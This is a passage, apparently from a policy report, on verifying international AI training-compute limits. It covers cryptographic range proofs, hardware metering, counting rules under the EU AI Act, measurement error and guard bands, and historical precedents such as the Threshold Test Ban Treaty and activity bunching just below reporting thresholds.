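Seven binary digits can represent only the whole numbers from 0 to 127. If the total had been 104, the gap would have been −4. Exponents in this example return to 0 after 508, so −4 is equivalent to 505, which is too large for seven binary digits.

A commitment to 0 is a power of 9, and a commitment to 1 becomes a power of 9 after division by 4. In the third step, State A has to show that it knows the exponent in one of these two cases. For each case it sends an opening number and then answers a challenge. It can answer correctly only if it knows the exponent or knew the challenge before it chose the opening number. The inspectorate picks a random number after it has seen both opening numbers, and the two challenges must add up to that number. State A can therefore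 fix one challenge in advance and fake that answer, but it cannot predict the other challenge, so it must know the exponent for that case. The inspectorate sees two correct answers and cannot tell which one State A faked.

A drafter first has to settle the number of digits, which should be the same for every party and enough to cover the whole span from zero to the limit. Three binary digits would be enough to express a gap of 6, but would reveal that the gap is at most 7 and so that the total is at least 93.

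Each cluster's commitment also needs its own range proof. Otherwise State A could hide a total of 120 by committing to 60, 60 and −26, which add up to 94. Morais and colleagues describe the same danger in payment systems, where a hidden negative payment would take money from the recipient.

Range proofs are already fast. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) used a compact method to prove that a client's order at a trading firm was below a cap. For numbers of up to 32 bits, creating a proof took 6.2 milliseconds on one ordinary cloud processor, and checking it took 1.0 millisecond. The proof was 608 bytes. A compute limit of 10^26 FLOP fits in 32 bits if it is counted in units of 10^17 FLOP, because it is then one billion.

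### What the proof establishes

State A has proved only that it knows three non-negative numbers that match the commitments 761, 23 and 387 and add up to no more than 100. It hasn't proved that those numbers describe its clusters. If a fourth cluster had contributed 20 units, bringing the real total to 114, State A could have left that cluster out and filed the same valid proof.

Gopalakrishna considers this gap between the committed value and the true record a more serious limitation than the resources needed to produce proofs. He links each proof to an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program read the value. So far he has tested the link only against a mock attestation authority.

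Range proofs can help with part of the completeness problem. In the earlier compute account, State A's declared uses left 6.8 million of 172.8 million chip-hours unexplained. State A could commit cryptographically to the chip-hours for each use and prove that the remainder was below 7 million without disclosing any entry. The inspectorate would still have to know how many chips there were and believe the entries.

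A stronger proof could show that a model came from specific data and a specific training procedure. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) found methods for separate stages of AI development but no working system that joined them all.

### Hardware that could supply the numbers

The most direct source would be the chips. A chip could count its own operations, commit to the count and add a digital signature. The signature shows which key signed the message and that nobody has changed the message since. The inspectorate would check the signatures and multiply the commitments, even for 60,000 chips, without ever seeing an individual count.

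*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a second processor between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can monitor all the data passing between them. Several such processors could combine their records to attest that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If anyone tries to open it, the system erases the signing key, and it can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

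Existing chips are not yet ready for this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but they were designed to find faults, and the operator's own software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

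In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside, rather than the chips. Their design doesn't require either side to trust a processor that the other controls. A device on each cable calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of all the traffic. The inspectorate receives only the hashes and can later demand the matching data, which a separate secure facility checks by repeating the computation. Passive optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything the inspectorate receives, so the operator can confirm that nothing else leaks out.

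Hashes of traffic fix a record against which inspectors can test declared workloads, but they do not count FLOP and cannot be added like Pedersen commitments. The taps are meant to make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out unnoticed, but they do not directly stop the run. They also depend on physical monitoring of the site to rule out hidden connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

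| Component | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commitments and range proofs | Working software |
| Billing records and site electricity meters | In use, but neither gives a secure count of FLOP |
| Information barrier for plutonium | Prototypes, none accepted by both host and inspector |
| Range proof linked to an attested program | Prototype, tested with a mock authority |
| Network taps that hash all traffic | Detailed design, not yet built |
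| Secure FLOP counters in sealed enclosures | Proposed, with years of development ahead |

### How far this removes the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman argued that states refuse inspections because the inspector learns too much. A range proof answers that objection for the reported quantity. State A can record its exact total in a form that cannot be changed later, and the inspectorate can confirm compliance without learning that the run reached 94% of the limit.

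Unlike an ordinary flag, the commitment also remains useful if the parties later lower the threshold. If the new threshold were 5 × 10^25 FLOP, State B could use its old commitment to prove that its run was below that level. State A could not, and its failure to provide a proof would reveal that its run was at or above the new threshold. The agreement should therefore specify who may demand a new proof and how often, because repeated proofs at different thresholds could disclose as much as a range report.

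A proof cannot include chips that the inspectorate doesn't know about, so inspectors still have to look for them. Inspectors also have to examine the seals on site, and cryptography doesn't limit what else they see there.

The parties must also agree on which operations to count. State A's run is above the limit if repeated operations count and below it if they don't, and a proof cannot determine which rule applies.

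Tampering may be the hardest problem. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign any record as if it came from that chip. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list protection against physical attacks by states as an open challenge. They also point out that a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the supply of AI chips. China would have reason to fear that an American-designed counter leaked its secrets, and to doubt the same counter's reports about American data centres. Petrie and colleagues respond that anyone should be able to examine the design and that all parties should be able to monitor the supply chain.

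A system that reveals only the answer is also difficult to repair. The American prototypes for the Trilateral Initiative had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, where no diagnostic data was available. Langner and colleagues say the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggested letting the host alone read error codes. If a compute proof failed, an inspectorate would also be unable to tell a software fault from a breach. The agreement should specify who may then open the commitments, and under what conditions.

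Operators could start using commitments before new chips are available by committing to figures from their existing logs. Inspectors could then check a random selection against other evidence. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. But inspectors who see the figures in those 3,200 records can estimate the total by multiplying the average by the number of records. To keep the total secret, the checks have to take place inside a facility that both sides trust and that reports only whether each record matches.

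## Deciding cases close to a limit or a range boundary

State A's run of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP is only 6% below the limit, so a small measurement error could hide a breach. Even with accurate measurements, the parties may get different totals because they disagree about which operations to include. Better instruments reduce measurement error, but only the text of the agreement can settle that disagreement.

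### Which operations count

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give companies detailed rules for counting this training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mistakes can be expensive because the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

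The guidelines generally require developers to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, but list some exceptions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission, similarly recommends counting all computation that directly updated the parameters of a deployed model, unless a clear criterion excludes it. With such a default, new techniques count as soon as they are invented.

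Each row of this table adds one item to State A's run. The amounts are invented, except in the last row, which repeats an earlier calculation. Counting any one of these items puts the run over the limit of 10^26 FLOP.

| Item | State A's total if it counts | Does the European Commission count it? |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the operations used 32-bit numbers, each worth two 16-bit operations | 1.03 × 10^26 | No, every operation counts once |
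| Hardware faults destroyed four days of work, which the developer repeated | 1.02 × 10^26 | Probably not |
| Trial runs to find good settings (7 × 10^24 FLOP) | 1.01 × 10^26 | Not if they only taught the engineers something |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer (7 × 10^24 FLOP) | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Synthetic data made up 3% of the training data | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes, unless the data is public |
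| The chips calculated some results twice to save memory | 1.25 × 10^26 | No |

The number format matters because an operation on longer numbers takes more work. Scher and colleagues count the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under this rule a developer who switches to 8-bit numbers cannot count each operation as half, and one who uses 32-bit numbers must count each as two. The European rule is simpler, since an auditor who calculates the total from the size of the model and its training data doesn't need to adjust it for the format.

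Lost work is harder to classify. Developers save copies of a model during training and restart from the latest copy after a fault, losing any work done since that copy was saved. An estimate based on chip-hours includes the lost work, but one based on the size of the model does not. The guidelines don't mention restarts. Their general rule suggests leaving the lost work out, because it contributed nothing to the finished model.

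Developers also make many trial runs to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each piece of data changes the model. The guidelines exclude experiments whose only benefit is what people learn from them. But the MIRI draft includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" in its definition of a training run, and it doesn't specify whether such a search and the main run that follows count as one run or two.

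The European Commission counts the computation a model uses to generate synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Generating the data can take more computation than training on it. If the developer keeps one token in ten, and the model generating the data is the same size as the one being trained, each kept token takes 20 operations per parameter to generate (ten tokens at two each) and six to train on. In the table, synthetic data therefore adds 10% to the total although it is only 3% of the training data. Publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

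### Changes to a model and reuse of earlier models

The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main training run starts as work on the same model, so the developer's own fine-tuning always adds to the model's total computation. A different company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This cutoff is relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more computation. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original amount uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This gives a cutoff of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the EU's higher-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP otherwise.

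A compute agreement should not copy this rule unchanged, because the European rule determines which company has the duties, not how much computation a model may contain. An outside company could add 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to State A's model and stay below a third, and the result would contain 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommended that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original computation. It found that fine-tuning improves performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, from roughly that point. But even adding 15% would take State A's model to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. A fixed limit on post-training, as in the MIRI draft, at least caps each addition at the same amount whatever the size of the original model.

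The European guidelines count computation per model, whereas the agreement in the invented example limits computation per run. Suppose a developer trains two models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and averages their parameters to make a third. Under the guidelines, the third model counts as using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although neither run exceeded 10^26. The drafter has to decide whether the limit applies to runs, models or both.

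A developer can also train a new model to imitate an older one, a method called distillation. The guidelines do not count the computation that trained the older model. Pistillo and Villalobos consider this a loophole and recommend that regulators allow for computation savings of up to about ten times when a developer reuses a model. If State B had distilled its model, its run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could count as up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This adjustment may better reflect the model's abilities, but it replaces a count that inspectors can check with a judgement about how much computation the developer saved.

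### What counts as one cluster

State A has two clusters of 9,800 and 9,500 H100-equivalents, each below the reporting line of 10,000. If they legally count as one cluster, the total is 19,300 and the cluster belongs on the register.

The MIRI draft treats chips as a single cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast links or work jointly. Scher and colleagues set the minimum link speed at 25 gigabits per second because that is faster than internet connections outside data centres. This suits their reporting threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, but large data centres in different cities may have links above this speed for ordinary business. In this example, the rule could count all of State A's clusters as a single cluster of 103,300. An agreement with a higher reporting threshold would need a higher minimum link speed, based on the bandwidth needed to train one large model across several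 sites.

The other two tests also need more detail. The drafter should specify how close buildings must be to share a location, since large sites often have several. The drafter should also specify how long two distant clusters still count as one after training a model together, for example for a week. Scher and colleagues avoid a further dispute over which chips are AI chips by counting any chips that someone could configure for AI, according to how fast they are.

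### The chance that an estimate hides a breach

Even after the parties have settled every counting rule, the estimate can be wrong. The hardware formula multiplies several uncertain figures, so errors tend to be proportional to the total. An estimate is about as likely to be too high by a factor of 1.1 as too low by the same factor. A log-normal distribution describes this pattern, in which the logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true figure follows a bell curve. The spread is the standard deviation of that logarithm. With a spread of 10%, about two thirds of estimates are within roughly 10% of the true figure.

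chance of a breach = 1 − Φ(ln(limit ÷ estimate) ÷ spread)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. For State A, ln(10^26 ÷ (9.4 × 10^25)) is 0.062. With a spread of 10%, the limit is 0.62 standard deviations above the estimate, and 27% of the curve lies above it. The calculation assumes that nobody had other reasons to expect a higher or lower figure.

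| Spread | Chance that State A's run exceeded 10^26 FLOP | Highest estimate with at most a 5% chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 27% | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 42% | 6.1 × 10^25 |

Even with a spread of 30%, the chance that State B's run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP exceeded the limit is less than one in ten million.

The European Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin partly because developers must estimate compute before training starts. If State A's developer reported 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP under this rule, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.6 × 10^25 to 1.22 × 10^26. The guidelines do not specify how often estimates may fall outside the margin. If 95% of estimates fell within it, the standard deviation would be about 15% and the chance of a breach about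 34%.

A developer whose estimate is just below the EU's threshold does not have to notify the Commission, but must keep monitoring its use of compute in case the total rises. Giving the developer the benefit of the doubt in this way is easier to accept in the AI Act, where exceeding the threshold brings extra duties, than in an agreement that bans runs above its threshold.

### Guard bands and who bears their cost

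A guard band is a margin below a limit, set so that measurement error rarely hides a breach. If measurement error has a spread of 10% and the tolerated risk of a hidden breach is 5%, a party has to keep its estimates below 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the guard band is 15% of the limit. To comply, State A would have had to end its run more than four days early.

A guard band based on each party's measurement spread restricts parties that train close to the limit, especially those with poor records. A party with a spread of 30% loses 39% of the limit, while one with a spread of 2% loses 3%, so each has a reason to measure more carefully. A fixed guard band for everyone would be simpler but would remove that incentive. It could also favour states whose chips have better counters.

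Without a guard band, the other parties bear the risk. If inspectors object only when they are 95% sure of a breach, and the spread is 10%, they would tolerate any estimate up to 1.18 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP more than the guard band would allow, a difference larger than State B's largest run. Negotiators who spend months on the limit but leave the standard of proof to the inspectorate may therefore have left the larger question undecided.

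Combining independent measurements narrows the guard band. If one estimate comes from chip-hours and another from the model's size, and each has a spread of 10%, their average has a spread of about 7%. If the average is still 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the chance that State A broke the limit falls from 27% to 19%. But averaging does not remove an error that both estimates share.

### How the three forms behave near a boundary

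Suppose State A's true figure was 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP and its estimate was 7% too low, which is an ordinary error for a spread of 10%. A quantity report would be off by 7%, but a flag stating "no run exceeded 10^26 FLOP" would be false about the one thing the agreement prohibits. The flag also wouldn't show whether the run exceeded the limit by 1% or by a factor of ten. An official who signs flags could reasonably insist on different wording, such as "our best estimate of every run was below 10^26 FLOP". That statement is still true if the estimate was honest, and inspectors can test it against the records.

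A flag is at least safe far from the limit. Range reports have more boundaries, and a small error can make a report false at each one. If run sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the share of reports that name the wrong range is:

share in the wrong range ≈ 0.8 × spread ÷ ln(ratio between the top and bottom of a range)

| Ranges | Spread of 2% | Spread of 10% | Spread of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
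| Tenfold | 0.7% | 3% | 10% |
| Half-decade | 1.4% | 7% | 21% |
| Factor of two | 2.3% | 12% | 34% |

By comparison, if measurement error has a spread of 10%, a single flag at 10^26 FLOP would be wrong for about 1% of runs between 10^24 and 10^27. Most wrongly reported ranges would be harmless, since only the boundary at the limit separates lawful runs from unlawful ones, but each would still be a false declaration. Ranges much narrower than the measurement error supports are therefore a poor choice.

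A report that gives a quantity and an error margin, such as "9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a spread of 10%", doesn't change abruptly at the limit. If the estimate rises from 9.9 × 10^25 to 10.1 × 10^25, the reported quantity changes by only 2%. Readers can also see how uncertain the case is. Whether a 27% chance of exceeding the limit counts as a breach still depends on the agreement's standard of proof.

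### Rules for doubtful cases

A party that is unsure which range applies can report the higher one. If it estimates 3 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take 10%, the true figure could be above the half-decade boundary at 3.2 × 10^25, so it reports the range above. Its report may be less accurate, but it avoids understating its activity. The rule also suits reporting thresholds, where the only consequence is an extra report. It doesn't work at the limit, because State A would have to declare a violation that probably didn't happen. A duty to notify the inspectorate of doubtful cases would be fairer there.

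If a party discovers that it exceeded a threshold, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires it to report the run and halt it if it is still under way. The run may resume only with the Technical Body's approval. The article does not specify whether prompt reporting reduces the penalty. A drafter who wants parties to admit mistakes should state explicitly that it does.

Clusters raise a different problem because they can shrink as well as grow. As chips fail and replacements arrive, a site might have 9,900 H100-equivalents in one quarter, then 10,100, 9,950 and 10,200. With a single threshold of 10,000, it would join the register, leave and join again within a year. The agreement could instead let a cluster leave only after it falls below 8,500. The AI Act uses a waiting period for a similar purpose. If the European Commission designates a model as high-risk on its own initiative, the developer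 must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider.

The parties can also agree to consult before making an accusation. Asking privately lets State A show its logs before either government takes a public position that would be embarrassing to abandon. The United States and the Soviet Union included a duty to consult in a treaty whose limit was hard to measure.

### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

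In July 1974 the two countries agreed to limit underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. The text, reproduced in *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, requires them to consult as necessary and to answer each other's inquiries. Weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, so the parties also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, according to the encyclopedia entry *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Such breaches would be "a cause for concern", and either side could ask for consultations about them.

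A similar allowance would help State A. If it completed a run of 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP every quarter, with a spread of 10% and independent errors, it would have a 71% chance of at least one breach in a year but only a 6% chance of more than two. The agreement would have to define "slight" numerically, which the understanding did not do. A party might also be tempted to plan on using its allowance.

The understanding did not resolve disagreements about how large the tests had been. Analysts estimated a test's yield from the strength of its seismic waves, using a formula based mainly on American tests in Nevada. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, so the formula overestimated yields in many other places. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) cites an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, which the formula put at 300 kilotons. Estimates for the Soviet site in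 Kazakhstan therefore needed a correction. The American method also had random error, with a standard deviation of about 35%. It was accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

When the limit took effect in 1976, a US Air Force monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. Its scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the formula needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, lawful tests near the limit could look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

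Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exploited the uncertainty. With the best correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but all were within the scatter expected from lawful tests. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also concluded that failing to account for geology had led to incorrect claims of cheating. These findings don't prove that every test was lawful, since a small excess would have been hidden by the same scatter.

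A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or below, and an equal chance of appearing to exceed 600, so a country that planned to cheat could not count on the error helping it. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered the method adequate for this reason. They expected to detect repeated violations and thought a single hidden one would bring little military advantage. Some officials nevertheless later treated the uncertainty itself as evidence of cheating. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300.

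The treaty already contained a way to reduce the error. Each side would give the other the yields of two past tests, as close to the limit as possible, from each geologically distinct area so that analysts could calibrate their formulas. But the exchange was due only at ratification, which the Senate twice failed to complete. The data arrived in June 1988, 12 years after the limit took effect.

The Reagan administration wanted on-site measurement instead. Its preferred method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the explosion. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it shortened indicated the yield. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic measurements could do about as well. In a joint experiment that year, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155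 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. American officials said the test had complied, and the Soviet news agency TASS reported that seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons.

A new protocol settled the dispute by combining seismic monitoring with on-site inspection for specific tests, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The U.S. Department of State (2025) still includes a section on it in its report on arms control compliance.

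In a compute agreement, assumed utilisation could cause the same trouble as the seismic correction. If inspectors assume 50% when State A's chips reached only 40%, they will estimate its run at about 1.18 × 10^26 FLOP and suspect a breach. The agreement should therefore require inspectors to report their best estimate and its spread separately, and put any caution into the guard band, where both sides can see it. The parties could also calibrate the estimate by monitoring a run of known size on each main type of cluster. A short run would be enough if it used the same hardware and software as a large one. The parties should exchange the results before the limit takes effect.

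## Activity kept just below a reporting line

More accurate estimates help a party that wants to report correctly, but a party can also arrange its activity so that it has nothing to report. State A may have done this with its clusters of 9,800 and 9,500 H100-equivalents, since the register in the invented agreement starts at 10,000.

### Why activity moves below a line

Some costs of registering a cluster hardly depend on its size. The operator has to prepare records, admit inspectors and perhaps wait for permission to make changes. An operator who planned a cluster slightly above the reporting line can avoid all this by building slightly less:

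width of the band that empties = fixed cost of reporting ÷ value of one more unit

Suppose clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents must be registered, registration costs $20 million over a cluster's lifetime, and each further H100-equivalent is worth $10,000 after its own costs. Operators who planned between 10,000 and 12,000 H100-equivalents then do better by stopping at 10,000. An operator who planned 11,000 loses $10 million by stopping there but saves the $20 million registration cost. One who planned 13,000 would lose $30 million, so it builds the full cluster and registers it.

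Economists call this kind of sudden jump in cost a notch, and an unusual concentration of amounts just below it bunching. Three kinds of behaviour can produce bunching:

- **Restraint:** the party really does less.
- **Splitting:** the party does as much as before, in parts that each fall below the line.
- **False figures:** the party does more than it reports.

The agreement is meant to keep activity below its limits. Keeping a cluster just below a reporting line is less useful, because the cluster shrinks only slightly and the inspectorate no longer sees any of it. Operators do this only with activity they had planned slightly above the line. Splitting can hide much larger activity. No operator would cut a cluster from 40,000 chips to 10,000 to save $20 million, but one might divide it into five if the parts worked almost as well as the whole. False figures can hide any amount that compute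 accounting fails to find.

### State A's two clusters

Each of the two clusters would need about ten months at 40% utilisation to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. If they could work together without losing speed, they would need five. Their sizes alone don't show whether State A divided one cluster to stay off the register.

Two sites could both end up just below the line unintentionally if each has a 10-megawatt electricity connection, which is enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

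Other evidence would be more useful than the sizes of the two clusters. If State A ordered the chips before negotiators chose the reporting line, it can't have planned the order around that line. If it moved several hundred chips elsewhere a week before the first report, it probably was trying to stay below the line. Inspectors could also check whether the buildings have unused power and space, and whether the two clusters have ever worked on the same model.

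### Evidence from taxes

Pakistan's income tax once had unusually large notches. Each tax bracket set a rate for a person's whole income, so earning one more rupee could raise the tax on all the others. At 300,000 rupees, the rate for self-employed people rose by 2.5 percentage points, so crossing that line added about 7,500 rupees in tax.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, examined about a million tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. They fitted a smooth curve to incomes away from the notches to estimate how many people would have reported each income if there were no notches. Among the self-employed, they found more people than estimated just below every notch and fewer just above it. The bunching was stronger at 300,000 rupees than at 200,000, where the rate rose by only one point.

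Just above each notch is a range of incomes where a person could work less and still have more money after tax. Kleven and Waseem estimate that 50% to 80% of self-employed people in these ranges, and about 90% of wage earners, stayed there. Experienced taxpayers made this mistake less often. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), concludes that the response would be extremely large if nothing held people back. Governments and large AI developers have lawyers and make few decisions of this size, so they would probably respond more consistently than Pakistani taxpayers did.

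The study's method can also separate restraint from false figures. Employers reported wages directly to the tax office, which made those figures hard to falsify. Bunching in the employers' figures was about two thirds as strong as in the same people's taxable income, so Kleven and Waseem attribute about two thirds of the response to real changes in earnings. An inspectorate could compare declared cluster sizes with electricity records in the same way. If only the declared sizes bunch below the line, some of them are probably false.

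One of the notches resembled a reporting line. Wage earners with incomes below 500,000 rupees did not have to file a return if their employer had reported their wages and they had no other income or deductions to declare. A 2008 reform removed the old tax notches but kept this exemption. Bunching disappeared at the former notches, except possibly at 500,000. That possible exception is weak evidence that paperwork alone can keep people below a line.

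### Evidence from mergers

In the United States, companies planning a large enough merger must notify the government beforehand and wait while officials decide whether to investigate. The size threshold determines only whether companies must report a merger, not whether the merger is legal, which makes it a closer precedent for a compute register than a tax bracket is.

In 2001 Congress raised the reporting threshold for mergers from between $10 million and $15 million to $50 million. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared the newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, he compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm customers, with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. He attributes effectively all of the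 rise to companies responding to weaker scrutiny. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), Congress relaxed other parts of the law at the same time, but the threshold was the most important change in practice.

The exemption therefore changed both which mergers companies attempted and which ones the government heard about. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the comparison is sound but objects that it cannot show whether the additional mergers did any harm. The industry categories are much broader than real markets, and the government blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine after it, too few to reveal a trend. This is a fair criticism of the conclusions for merger policy, but it does not undermine the finding relevant here,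 that activity responds to a reporting line.

Companies also became less open about deals they did not have to report. Wollmann's later study of more than 123,000 mergers, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, finds that the parties did not publish the price in about 60% of cases. After 2001, deals without a published price increased by nearly 50% relative to deals with one. A compute register could unintentionally lead developers to stop publicising clusters below the reporting line, where satellites are also least reliable.

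Neither study by Wollmann looks for bunching directly. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart did so for US deals from 2001 to 2019 and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021). They found an unusual number of deals just below the notification line. Three checks suggest that the line caused it:

- The government adjusts the line every year, and the bunching moved with it.
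- There was no bunching at the following year's line, which did not yet apply.
- There was none among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt.

*Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains that the exemption is based on the assumption that small mergers are unlikely to harm competition. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that deals just below the line were more likely to be between direct competitors, which fits that assumption poorly. Many mergers also go unreported because of the line. According to the journal version of their study, *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, the vast majority of US mergers now go without antitrust review.

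Many of the deals below the reporting line included payments that depended on the acquired company's later results, which gave the buyer some freedom in valuing the deal. Counting rules can give an AI developer similar freedom. If the agreement does not specify whether repeated operations count, a developer can choose the interpretation that puts its run below the line without lying.

### Cash deposits just below $10,000

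American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 and add together a customer's transactions on the same day. Since 1986, federal law has prohibited structuring, or breaking up a transaction to evade the report. Structuring is a crime even if the money came from a legal source, but prosecutors must prove that the person meant to evade the report.

Enforcement of this law shows how a ban on splitting can hurt people whose money is legal. The tax authority seized the bank accounts of small businesses because they made frequent deposits below $10,000. One Michigan grocer made such deposits because his insurance covered no more than $10,000 in cash on the premises. In 2017 a Treasury watchdog reviewed a sample of these cases and found that the money appeared to come from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019.

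The grocer's insurance limit happened to match the reporting line, much as a 10-megawatt connection matches the line for clusters. A pattern of activity just below the line can be reason to ask for an explanation, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a penalty.

### The Zapad 2017 exercise

The Vienna Document is an agreement among European, North American and Central Asian states to be open about their military activities. Under its 2011 version, a state must announce most land exercises in advance if they involve at least 9,000 troops, and must invite observers from the other states if they involve at least 13,000.

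In September 2017 Russia and Belarus held an exercise called Zapad and declared about 12,700 troops, 98% of the number that would have required observers. Officials in several NATO states estimated the total at from about 60,000 to more than 100,000. Much of the difference came from other exercises that Russia held around the same time and treated as separate. Belarus voluntarily invited some foreign observers, but NATO said this fell short of the access the Vienna Document requires.

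The dispute was hard to settle because observers had a right to check the declared number only if it reached 13,000. A compute agreement creates the same problem if inspectors may visit only clusters on the register. To prevent this, inspectors need the right to check that unregistered clusters are below the reporting line.

The declaration was still more useful than a bare statement that the exercise was below the observation line of 13,000. Other governments could compare the declared figure of 12,700 with their own intelligence, and its closeness to the line gave them a reason to look harder.

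### Chips designed around export controls

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that had both high computing speed and fast links to other chips. NVIDIA's A100 met both thresholds. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second, below the threshold of 600.

A year later the US government dropped the criterion for links and set new lines, partly based on speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which scores about 2,370, just below a line at 2,400. The H20 was much slower than the H100 but had more memory, which made it useful for running large models. The RTX 4090 D, a gaming card for the Chinese market, scores about 4,700, just below another line at 4,800. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo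 warned that she would immediately restrict any chip that a company redesigned around a particular line to enable AI. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20, then relaxed its position a few months later.

NVIDIA kept to the published rules, which is what an export limit requires, and some of its redesigned chips were slower. The government complained that the limits were based on the wrong measurements, or on only some of the right ones.

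The A800 also shows the weakness of a rule that applies only when a product meets two criteria, because a designer can avoid the rule by reducing whichever property is easier to give up. The 2023 US executive order on AI had this form. According to Ansari, it required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. The MIRI draft is harder to design around because a cluster must be registered if it exceeds the line for either speed or memory.

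### What is known about AI training thresholds

There are too few reliable figures to tell whether developers already keep training runs below legal thresholds. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of training compute for only some well-known models. Ansari notes that the rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that no one has tested how accurate such reports are when a developer wants to deceive.

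One model trained with less compute than a reporting threshold does not prove that its developer was trying to avoid reporting. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold of 10^26 in California's law on advanced AI, but OpenAI could have chosen a run of that size because of cost, available chips or the design of the model. The figure is also an outside estimate, and the run was well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

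There may be little bunching while models grow quickly. The compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. At that rate, a developer at half the threshold would reach it in about six months, so staying below it would soon mean falling behind. An international limit that slowed this growth would give developers more reason to stay below a reporting line.

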